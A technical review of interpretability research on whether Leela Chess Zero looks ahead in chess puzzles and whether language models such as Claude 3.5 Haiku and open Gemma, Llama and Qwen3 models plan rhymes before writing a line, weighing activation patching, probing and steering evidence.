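In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most, because the inputs were otherwise identical. In the late layers, the first move's target square mattered most, because the network calculates the move's score from it. In the middle layers, the third move's target square became important. Replacing the hidden state there in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing it at the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the example,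 information stored at h4 therefore affects whether Leela moves its knight to g6.

When the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12 stood out. This head often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, each of which sets how much one square receives from another. The entry linking these two squares was the largest in 29.8% of the puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

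Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked this flow in the heads that matched the piece, but left the link between the rook's starting square and h4 intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to compute. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the flow in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

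Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target square. An ordinary linear probe reads one hidden state, but this one compares two, in the same way that an attention head compares a query with a key:

score of square y = (U × hidden state at y) · (V × hidden state at the first move's target) + c

U, V and c are learned, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of the test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The accuracy was this high partly because the researchers had kept only puzzles that Leela solves and whose moves are nearly forced.

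### Could a learned pattern give the same results?

These experiments show that Leela contains information about the third move's target square and that this information affects the first move. The puzzles were a small and unusual selection, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim Leela looks ahead in every position.

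The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first and second moves have the same target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. All the effects are weaker in the puzzles where the two squares differ, and the single entry in L12H12 matters less there than the other 4,095 together. The most striking result therefore applies mainly to sacrifices.

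A network that played through the line internally would also need to represent the opponent's reply, but patching the reply's target square has little effect, even when it differs from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. Cruz later found that probes could recover the opponent's moves with high accuracy, so the information is present, but he did not find a strong direct effect on Leela's choice either.

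Most of these results also fit the rival explanation that h4 already stands out on the present board. If Leela had learned to mark tactically important squares, patching h4 would still reduce the probability of the knight move, L12H12 could carry the mark to g6, and a probe could find it.

A puzzle in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows why this explanation is plausible. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White captures it with a pawn, and Black gives checkmate by moving a rook to h6. The researchers read out how the network would rank the moves if it stopped after each layer. The knight sacrifice first ranked highest after layer 6 and was leading again after layer 11. After layer 12, the network briefly ranked the immediate rook move to h6 highest, at 52%, although playing it then loses. The sacrifice then regained the lead and reached 88% in the final output. In this puzzle, at least,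 the network ranked the rook move highly as a move to play immediately while it was still settling on the sacrifice that has to come first.

The piece-movement heads are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If Leela were only marking h4 as important, the rook heads in particular would not have to carry information away from h4, where no rook stands yet. The altered boards are also evidence against it, since a pattern simple enough for the weak network to detect should have changed that network's output. But Leela is about 280 times larger than the weak network and could have learned far subtler patterns, including one for squares where a rook would give check.

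Jenner and colleagues did not directly test whether the representation of the rook move depends on the knight move. One such test would make the knight move impossible without changing the rook's prospects on the current board. They also acknowledge that they cannot explain precisely how lookahead works in Leela.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz applied the same methods to later moves, using the original puzzles for lines of up to five moves and another 2,200 puzzles for lines of seven. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so "seven moves ahead" counts the current move and the opponent's three replies.

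Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square and analysed each group with at least 50 examples. Patching the fifth move's target square reduced the probability of the first move in most groups. The effect of a later move was usually strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weakest when the player moved to the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern held for the third and fifth moves, although not in every comparison. L12H12 sometimes carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's.

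Cruz infers that Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths, which would be efficient for a network that looks ahead. However, in three-move puzzles without a capture on the first move's square, no single head had a strong effect. A mechanism that depends so heavily on captures could also be a learned pattern for exchanges.

The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its target square had a small effect in most groups, and a probe located the square only slightly more accurately than a probe on a random network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the network's lookahead. The results for the fifth move are a safer guide to how far the lookahead extends.

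He also looked for evidence that Leela represents more than one line. For this he used puzzles with two promising first moves, A and B, each with a probability of at least 30%. Each also had to lead to a predictable reply and a predictable third move, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Out of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified, and the groups in the main results contained 36 to 111 puzzles each.

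Patching the target square of line B's third move often increased the odds of line A's first move, and vice versa. This comes close to the test for search described earlier, because disturbing one continuation changes the preference between the first moves. But the probabilities of the legal moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely. Leela could score the two lines separately and compare them only when it converts the scores to probabilities.

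Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report something similar in a newer Leela network called BT4. They used transcoders and a corresponding method for attention to trace the features that contribute to each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. This could be a basic form of search, but it lacks the revision of estimates that makes Leela's external tree search effective.

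Cruz's puzzles with two lines also provide some of the better evidence against a general mark for important squares. When both lines involved a capture of the kind that L12H12 responds to, the head carried information from each line's third move only to that line's first move. A general mark on a square would be equally relevant to both first moves, so this suggests that the network has information about which later move belongs with which earlier one. The samples are small, though, and Cruz concludes that he cannot definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

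### Correct moves that the network drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports many puzzles in which Leela's lookahead finds the winning move but Leela does not play it. The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what a network would predict if it stopped early. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the hidden states to the network's output stage to get move probabilities.

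Readouts from later layers play better chess. In a tournament between the readouts, the rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1117 after layer 11, then rose to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after layer 14, the final layer. The sharp rise begins at layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move to the first.

Yet the final layers also lose some correct answers. In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen with a capture on b1 and give checkmate on the next turn. The sacrifice was the top choice from layer 8 to layer 13, with a probability of 57% at layer 13. In the final output, a quiet pawn move overtook it by 36.1% to 36.0%. The researchers call these positions forgotten puzzles. They found them in several other Leela networks but examined the causes in only one.

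A correct move in a middle layer is not by itself evidence of lookahead. In this puzzle, the first layer already gave the queen sacrifice a probability of 63%, and early layers often favour captures of any kind. The researchers therefore selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and repeated the three main tests. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

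The results resembled those for solved puzzles. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles. Removing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe for the third move reached 79%, and the table gives the figure for solved puzzles.

| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
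|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the correct move after layer 13 | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the final output | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Average estimated chance of winning before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Average estimated chance of winning after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

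The researchers also tested whether lookahead had originally caused the network to rank the correct move first. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated lookahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Removing the entry in L12H12 displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the other entries in that head. When they also removed the corresponding entry in a second head, the share rose to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because information can reach the first move's square by other routes. They are good evidence that lookahead is responsible for the intermediate answer in many of these positions, but the rest may have other causes.

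The last two rows of the table cast some doubt on the idea that the network has solved the puzzle internally. They come from a second output of the same network, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In forgotten puzzles, this output rates a loss as more likely than a win before the correct move, and this reverses only when the network receives the board after the move. So although some part of the network favours the right move, the network as a whole does not evaluate the position as winning.

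### A preference for safe play

Nearly nine in ten forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that late layers favour safety. To measure this, they used handwritten formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, which score features of a position such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each layer's readout would change a given feature on average:

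preference for a feature = sum over legal moves of P(move) × (feature after the move − feature before it)

Early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used steering to weaken these preferences. They found the direction in the hidden states that most increased the final network's preference for a feature, averaged it over 10,000 positions from computer games, and added or subtracted it at every square. The best setting weakened Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Applied after layer 13, it raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered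 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it.

The same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than bring out answers the network had already found. The 71.7% figure therefore does not show that lookahead had found the answer in that share of puzzles. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive moves, and a general push towards sacrifices, checks and captures would solve some puzzles by luck. The researchers tested for this by measuring how well each Stockfish feature picks out such moves. Features that picked them out better tended to recover more puzzles, but three of the four safety features recovered more than this relationship predicted.

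Steering at layer 2 is further evidence for the override. It was nearly as effective as steering at layer 13, but the probability of the correct move stayed close to normal through the middle layers. About three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer, which suggests steering mostly weakened a late preference rather than strengthening the earlier computation.

### How lookahead can be active without deciding the move

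Lookahead and a preference for safety can both influence the choice of move at the same time. In a simplified example with only two legal moves, each move's score is the sum of a contribution from lookahead and a contribution from the preference for safety.

| Move | From lookahead | From safety | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | +2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Quiet move | 0 | +1 | 1 | 62% |

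The network plays the quiet move. Removing the contribution from lookahead lowers the probability of the sacrifice from 38% to 8%, so lookahead affects the output. Halving the contribution from safety instead raises that probability to 68% and makes the sacrifice the top choice. Leela's layers interact in more complicated ways than simple addition, but the results on forgotten puzzles show the same pattern. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network did not look ahead.

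When run on the forgotten puzzles, the search that produced Leela's training data devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training target does not explain the error. These positions probably never occurred in training, and the network may have applied a preference that works well in ordinary games but fails here. The full engine can usually correct the error by searching. It found the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it searched 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it searched 2,048.

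Elsewhere, the final layer is very useful. It adds about 600 rating points to the readout from layer 13, and in nearly a quarter of the solved puzzles, the correct move was not the top choice until this layer. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a newer Leela network. Further training on puzzles alone made it much better at tactics but lowered its rating without search by roughly 260 points. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice.

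A late preference can even put another move ahead of a win that requires no later moves. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Its features correctly represented a bishop's support for the queen's attack. Lin and colleagues traced the preference for the other capture to features that gave too much weight to White's own defence.

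## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhymes before writing the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably chose the rhyme in the carrot couplet before writing the second line. It represented "rabbit" at the line break, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and some of the words leading up to it. How often the model writes couplets this way is much less certain, and a later study of far smaller models did not find the same mechanism.

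### From the rhyme back to the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the finished couplet to the features that had raised the probability of "rabbit". Important parts of the pathway ran through the line break. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped to activate other features at the end of the line that pushed the output towards "rabbit".

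To test this pathway, the researchers changed the features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the line ended in "habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The model then wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but, as Anthropic acknowledges, no longer rhymed.

The researchers then tried the intervention at one token position at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", injecting "green", and measuring the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress at other positions. The injection is more informative than the suppression because they could add "green" anywhere.

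They also traced the word "like", which comes three words before the rhyme. The same "rabbit" features contributed to "like" by activating features that typically respond just before a comparison such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that leads to "habit". When they resampled the whole line 500 times per intervention, its structure changed to suit the new ending.

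The researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, without injection, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

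A different method later gave a similar result on the carrot couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an English description of the hidden state at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the edited description back into a hidden state and replaced the original with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku then consistently produced "mouse", although the first line still ended in "grab it". The method doesn't use a transcoder, so the original finding doesn't depend entirely on one.

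### Which results count against constraint satisfaction

A "rabbit" feature at the line break is, by itself, weak evidence that the model chose the rhyme in advance. The model could associate a carrot and the sound of "grab it" with rabbits without using that association to write the next line. The features for the rhyme sound could just represent the sound the next line has to match.

Suppressing "rabbit" gives stronger evidence, because the ending changed even though the text still contained "grab it". By itself, this result supports only forward planning, since the model could have used the stored word just for the rhyme.

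The change to "like" shows that the plan also affected the rest of the line. A representation of a specific later word altered an earlier word, which lookahead requires and constraint satisfaction rules out.

The "rabbit" feature might represent the topic of animals rather than a goal, though, and that topic alone could make a comparison more likely. Lindsey and colleagues count "Soft and slow like a timid hare" as a success for the "rabbit" injection, which suggests that the feature represents some of the animal's meaning as well as the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edit also changed the topic, since it replaced the carrots with cheese.

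However, the model usually put the injected word at the end of the line, after several other words. A topic alone does not explain this, since it could bring "green" into any part of the line, and a simple push towards the word itself would probably produce it immediately. The earlier words sometimes prepare for the injected word well, as "meadow's verdant" does for "green", but they do not always do so. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

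Lindsey and colleagues also describe the model as considering multiple alternatives. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the model switched to "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit". This suggests that the model had a second candidate available, but not that it compared the lines the two words would lead to, so the result is not evidence of search.

### How often the model plans

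The 70% figure comes from injecting features, so it shows that the hidden state at the line break can control the ending of many different poems. It does not measure the share of poems in which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme without intervention. To estimate that share, researchers would have to suppress the features already active in a random sample of poems and count how often the line changes.

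Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is the closest available figure for how often the model plans its rhymes. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or that the model does not always plan. The model could also be planning in fewer than half of the poems, because a feature can be present without affecting the line.

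"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its case studies as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", because its method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried. A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues adds that each attribution graph traces what happened on a single prompt and does not directly reveal a general algorithm.

Anthropic is less cautious in its account for general readers. It writes that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", without mentioning that planned words appeared in only about half of the poems. In the carrot couplet, "many words ahead" means seven, the length of the second line. The experiments support the claim that the model can plan a rhyme that far ahead and sometimes does.

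### A stress test on small open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far the result extends to open models by dividing it into three claims:

- the intervention works at only one position;
- that position is the line break, well before the rhyme;
- features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

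The first claim is compatible with constraint satisfaction, because an intervention just before the rhyme could change the word directly. Evidence of planning has to come from the other two claims.

Jacopin used four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme sound. One prompt is a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line stops at "And found a hidden passage", so the model has to supply only the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word, in this case "around", at every position and at eight strengths.

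Each combination responded at a single position, so the first claim held. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six of the seven combinations and the token before it in the other. The line breaks had no effect. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps, each pairing a prompt with an injected rhyme. In the 247 sweeps with a detectable effect, the effect was always strongest at the last token.

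Even where the intervention worked, it was often too weak to change the text. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B, but no more than about 0.009 in the five combinations that used Qwen3 models.

The last token stands out mostly because of a general property of the network. A feature added there can affect the next word directly, whereas a feature added earlier has to act through attention. When Jacopin injected random features as a control, 25 of 30 had their largest effect on their own favoured word at the last token. None raised that word's probability above 0.003, so the size of the effect does depend on the feature.

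The same explanation does not work for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sweep by Lindsey and colleagues found the effect at the line break. If the sweep had only located the position where any intervention is most powerful, the effect should have appeared just before "rabbit".

### When the model has a whole line to write

Writing only one more word requires no planning, so Jacopin also ended the prompts at the line break after the third line and had the models write the fourth. This produced 8,640 lines under four conditions. The table compares lines written without steering with lines written when Jacopin suppressed the natural rhyme and injected another word at the line break.

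| Model and number of transcoder features | Lines per condition | Began with the injected word: unsteered | Began with the injected word: steered | Ended on its rhyme: unsteered | Ended on its rhyme: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 | 720 | 0 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million | 720 | 0 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 | 540 | 1 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 per layer | 180 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

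In Gemma and Llama, the intervention strongly affected the next word but not the rhyme. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still rhymes with "about". The Qwen3 result is less informative because the injection barely affected even the first word.

The increase from 21 to 38 in the first row is misleading. Some lines began with "around" and later repeated it or ended on "found", so they counted as successes without any change of plan. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained "around", the count was 17 without steering and zero with it. The original analysis plan did not include this recount, but even the uncorrected figures are far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues report.

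Jacopin also scanned every active feature for the third part of the claim, a plan stored at the line break. Features favouring the upcoming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. Jacopin used one prompt per combination and judged each feature by the words it promotes, so the scan could have missed a plan in a less obvious form.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require identifying the right features. Jacopin paired poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then replaced the hidden state at the line break in one poem with the corresponding state from the other, at every layer at once, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

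The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching. A difference this small could easily be chance. The two hidden states differed measurably, so the line break contained information about the word before it, but the model seems not to have used that information for the rhyme. The original rhyme word was still in the text, and the model could have attended to it there.

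This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't store a plan at the line break, at least on these poems. But without patching, only 357 of the 1,260 lines (28%) had the right rhyme, so there may have been few plans to find. The experiment also covers only this model, because Llama rhymed too rarely on poems of this form.

### Why the later result limits the claim

Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), presented similar sweeps on Gemma and Llama as a replication of the Claude result. Its original April abstract stated that the "planning-site spike replicates with identical geometry". The sweeps did have a similar shape, with an effect at only one position. But that position was the last token of the prompt, as Jacopin made explicit in the September paper, so the sweeps supported only the first of the three claims.

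The September paper also corrects an error in the earlier analysis, which had measured three rhyme features in Gemma at the wrong point in the network and found them active at the last token. When measured at the right point, the features had exactly zero activity at that token.

The two papers also treat negative results differently. In April, Jacopin reported that six other methods had failed to detect planning and concluded that transcoders were necessary to detect it. In September, he took the failure of activation patching as evidence that the plan might not be there. The later interpretation seems better supported, because by then the transcoder experiments had also failed to find a plan at the line break.

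Jacopin calls the September result a boundary condition, not a refutation. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models he tested, and planning may appear only above a certain size. Other research gives this some support. Ma and Rui found that information about the rhyme at the line break emerges in larger models, and Hanna and Ameisen found more successful planning in larger models on simpler tasks.

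The two studies also looked for features in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues worked back from a finished line and found features at the line break that had contributed to its ending. Jacopin had no tool for this and instead scanned the transcoders for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such a search tends to find features that matter just before the model outputs a word, and it can miss features that represent the word as a distant goal.

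The search method probably does not fully explain the failure to find a plan. Nainani and colleagues still found no plan in a version of Gemma 2 2B when they worked back from the model's own completion of the carrot couplet. Together with the patching result, this makes it more likely that the small model chooses its rhyme late.

Model size may not be the whole explanation either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the line-break state in the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the rhyme did not change. Adding the difference between the edited and original descriptions changed it only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, matter most at another layer, or be reconstructed imperfectly by their method. Jacopin's patch covered every layer and used real hidden states, which rules out the last two explanations for Gemma, but it would still miss a plan spread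 over several tokens.

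## Do open models plan a rhyme or look back at the rhyme word?

Two studies of open models altered the hidden state at the rhyme word, the last word of a couplet's first line, and both found that the second line then often ended on a different sound. Maar and colleagues conclude that models store a plan for the rhyme there, and that such planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, whereas Ma and Rui conclude that most models simply condition on the rhyme word, looking back at it as they write.

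An effect at the rhyme word is consistent with both planning and looking back. Telling them apart requires evidence from other positions, such as the line break, and from the words leading up to the rhyme.

### What a change at the rhyme word can show

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most came in two versions, one trained only on text and one trained further to follow instructions. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the first lines, and kept 20 lines per family for testing. They then steered the models from one family to another, using 20 pairs such as "-ing" to "-air". For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position where steering worked best.

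Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models, steering produced the target sound about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct rhyme. The exceptions were the text-only versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

Maar and colleagues argue that changing an early position could alter a later word predictably only if the early position represented the plan. The argument fails at the rhyme word because that position also holds the constraint, as "grab it" does in the carrot couplet. Even in a model with no plan, making the hidden state at "wing" resemble the state at "light" would change the rhyme, just as replacing the word in the prompt would.

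Ma and Rui's activation patching experiment resembles changing the prompt even more closely. Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Before the first layer, the hidden state at that position represents only the word, so swapping the states at that stage would turn one prompt into the other. After a layer or two, the other positions have received only a little information from the original word. In one example, Ma and Rui swapped the states at layer 1, and the model completed the second line as "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

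The experiment does show that the effect depends on the particular word. When Ma and Rui replaced the state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the other rhyme almost never appeared. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word remained effective in later layers, so the models were still using that position late in their computation, as they would if they were looking back at the word.

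### The line break matters in two models

Patching or steering the line break leaves the hidden state at the rhyme word intact, so it should have little effect if the model gets the sound directly from the rhyme word.

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families. The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer at once. Each figure is a percentage of 100 lines.

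| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3 27B responded strongly at the line break. Ma and Rui then patched this model one layer at a time. Patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching the line break alone produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. However, a larger steering experiment showed the same shift from the rhyme word to the line break, where steering succeeded 85% to 95% of the time from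 layer 30 to layer 40.

Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma 3 27B, as well as in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In both models, it was slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme word. Size alone cannot explain which models use the line break, because Gemma 2 9B does and Llama-3 70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, does not. Neither group knows why the Gemma models differ from the others.

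The two studies therefore largely agree about where the rhyme information is. In most open models, the second line depends on the rhyme word, and in one or two it also depends on the line break. The studies disagree about whether dependence on the rhyme word counts as planning. By Maar and colleagues' definition, a planning representation only has to encode properties of the later word. Any word that rhymes with "wing" shares its ending sound, so the representation at "wing" meets this requirement once the model has encoded that sound.

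### Information that most models do not use

Probes give different results from patching. Ma and Rui compared their probes at the line break with others at the first token of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes at the line break did better, which would not be expected if models merely accumulated context as they read.

The advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the two positions rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest ones. Yet patching the line break had almost no effect in those largest models, so they apparently don't use the rhyme information present there.

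Jacopin found a small instance of the same mismatch in Qwen3-1.7B. Two features for the poem's natural rhyme were weakly active at line breaks, but intervening there did not change the rhyme.

As a negative control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, so its predictability isn't a general property of hidden states.

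The control does not favour planning over constraint satisfaction, though. In ordinary text, the context usually doesn't determine the eighth token ahead, but the first line of a couplet limits the second line's ending to words with a certain sound. A probe that detected only this limit would also do much better on couplets than on ordinary text.

### Does the line break hold a word or a sound?

Even in Gemma-3 27B, the state at the line break may contain only a copy of the required sound. The model would then look back at the line break for the same constraint that other models retrieve from the rhyme word. The state at the line break would hold a plan for a particular word only if it contained information that the rhyme word alone does not supply, such as a preference for "night" over "light".

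Ma and Rui traced how the information reaches the line break. They ranked attention heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads gave the rhyme word at least 95% of their attention. Patching the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but patching the top five together changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

They then isolated the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break. In a first run, they replaced only the rhyme word's hidden state and saved the heads' outputs at the line break. In a second run, they left the rhyme word unchanged and inserted the saved outputs. Replacing the five heads' outputs this way changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

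Most of the relevant information at the line break therefore comes directly from the rhyme word. Patching the MLP outputs there had no effect, although a model would plausibly need MLPs to turn a sound into a choice of word. This suggests that the line break holds a copied sound rather than a chosen word, but it is not conclusive. If an MLP chose a word using the sound supplied by the heads, patching that MLP alone might have no effect, because the heads would still supply the original sound. The scoring can't separate the two explanations either, because it counts any word with the right sound as a success.

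Other evidence also suggests that the model carries forward a sound. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state into features, and found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". In couplets on this sound, the feature was active at the rhyme word and at the line break after the first line, but not at the line break after the second, where the couplet needs no further rhyme. The model therefore seems to copy the sound forward only when it will be useful. This looks like pre-caching, in which a model prepares for later text without having to choose a word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks, which fits the failure of steering there.

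Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards a particular word within one rhyme family. They collected first lines that led to "night" at least 80% of the time and others that led to "light" as often, then built a steering vector from the difference between the two sets at the line break. On a new first line ending in "tight", the vector changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Both words rhyme with "tight", so the Gemma 3 27B result is the best sign that the line break in that model can influence the choice of word as well as the sound. But only a handful of first lines met the 80% threshold, and they strongly suggested one word or the other. The vector may have carried the lines' subject matter, which could make one word more likely even if the model hadn't planned it.

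Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally uses the state at the line break or whether that state has an effect only when a patch inserts it. Maar and colleagues help to answer this with an experiment that prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer complete the couplets well. With only the rhyme word blocked, it still rhymed well, so it must have been able to use the information at the line break without a patch. It also rhymed well with only the line break blocked. Each position can therefore substitute for the other, although the words leading up to the rhyme prepared for it best when both were available.

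### Small models that look up the rhyme late

Research on Qwen3 models shows how a network can rhyme without choosing the rhyme word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes. In each model up to that size, Hanna and Ameisen traced the features behind up to 100 successful rhymes.

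In one couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The traced features showed little sign of a plan when the model started the second line. Partway through, features that usually respond near the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound of "stayed" were active there, and the model copied that sound into the second line, where it raised the probability of rhyming words until the model wrote "laid".

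Hanna and Ameisen tested the main steps by changing the features involved. When they strengthened the features for "near the end of a line" just after the second line had begun, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models produced several, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, the same models' rhyming accuracy fell below 20% on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. The rest of the text was still fluent, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the models' writing.

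Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the features for the sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because the features had a causal effect on a later word. But like steering at the rhyme word, the intervention changed the representation of a sound that was already in the text, so it does not rule out that the models looked back at that sound only when they chose the rhyme.

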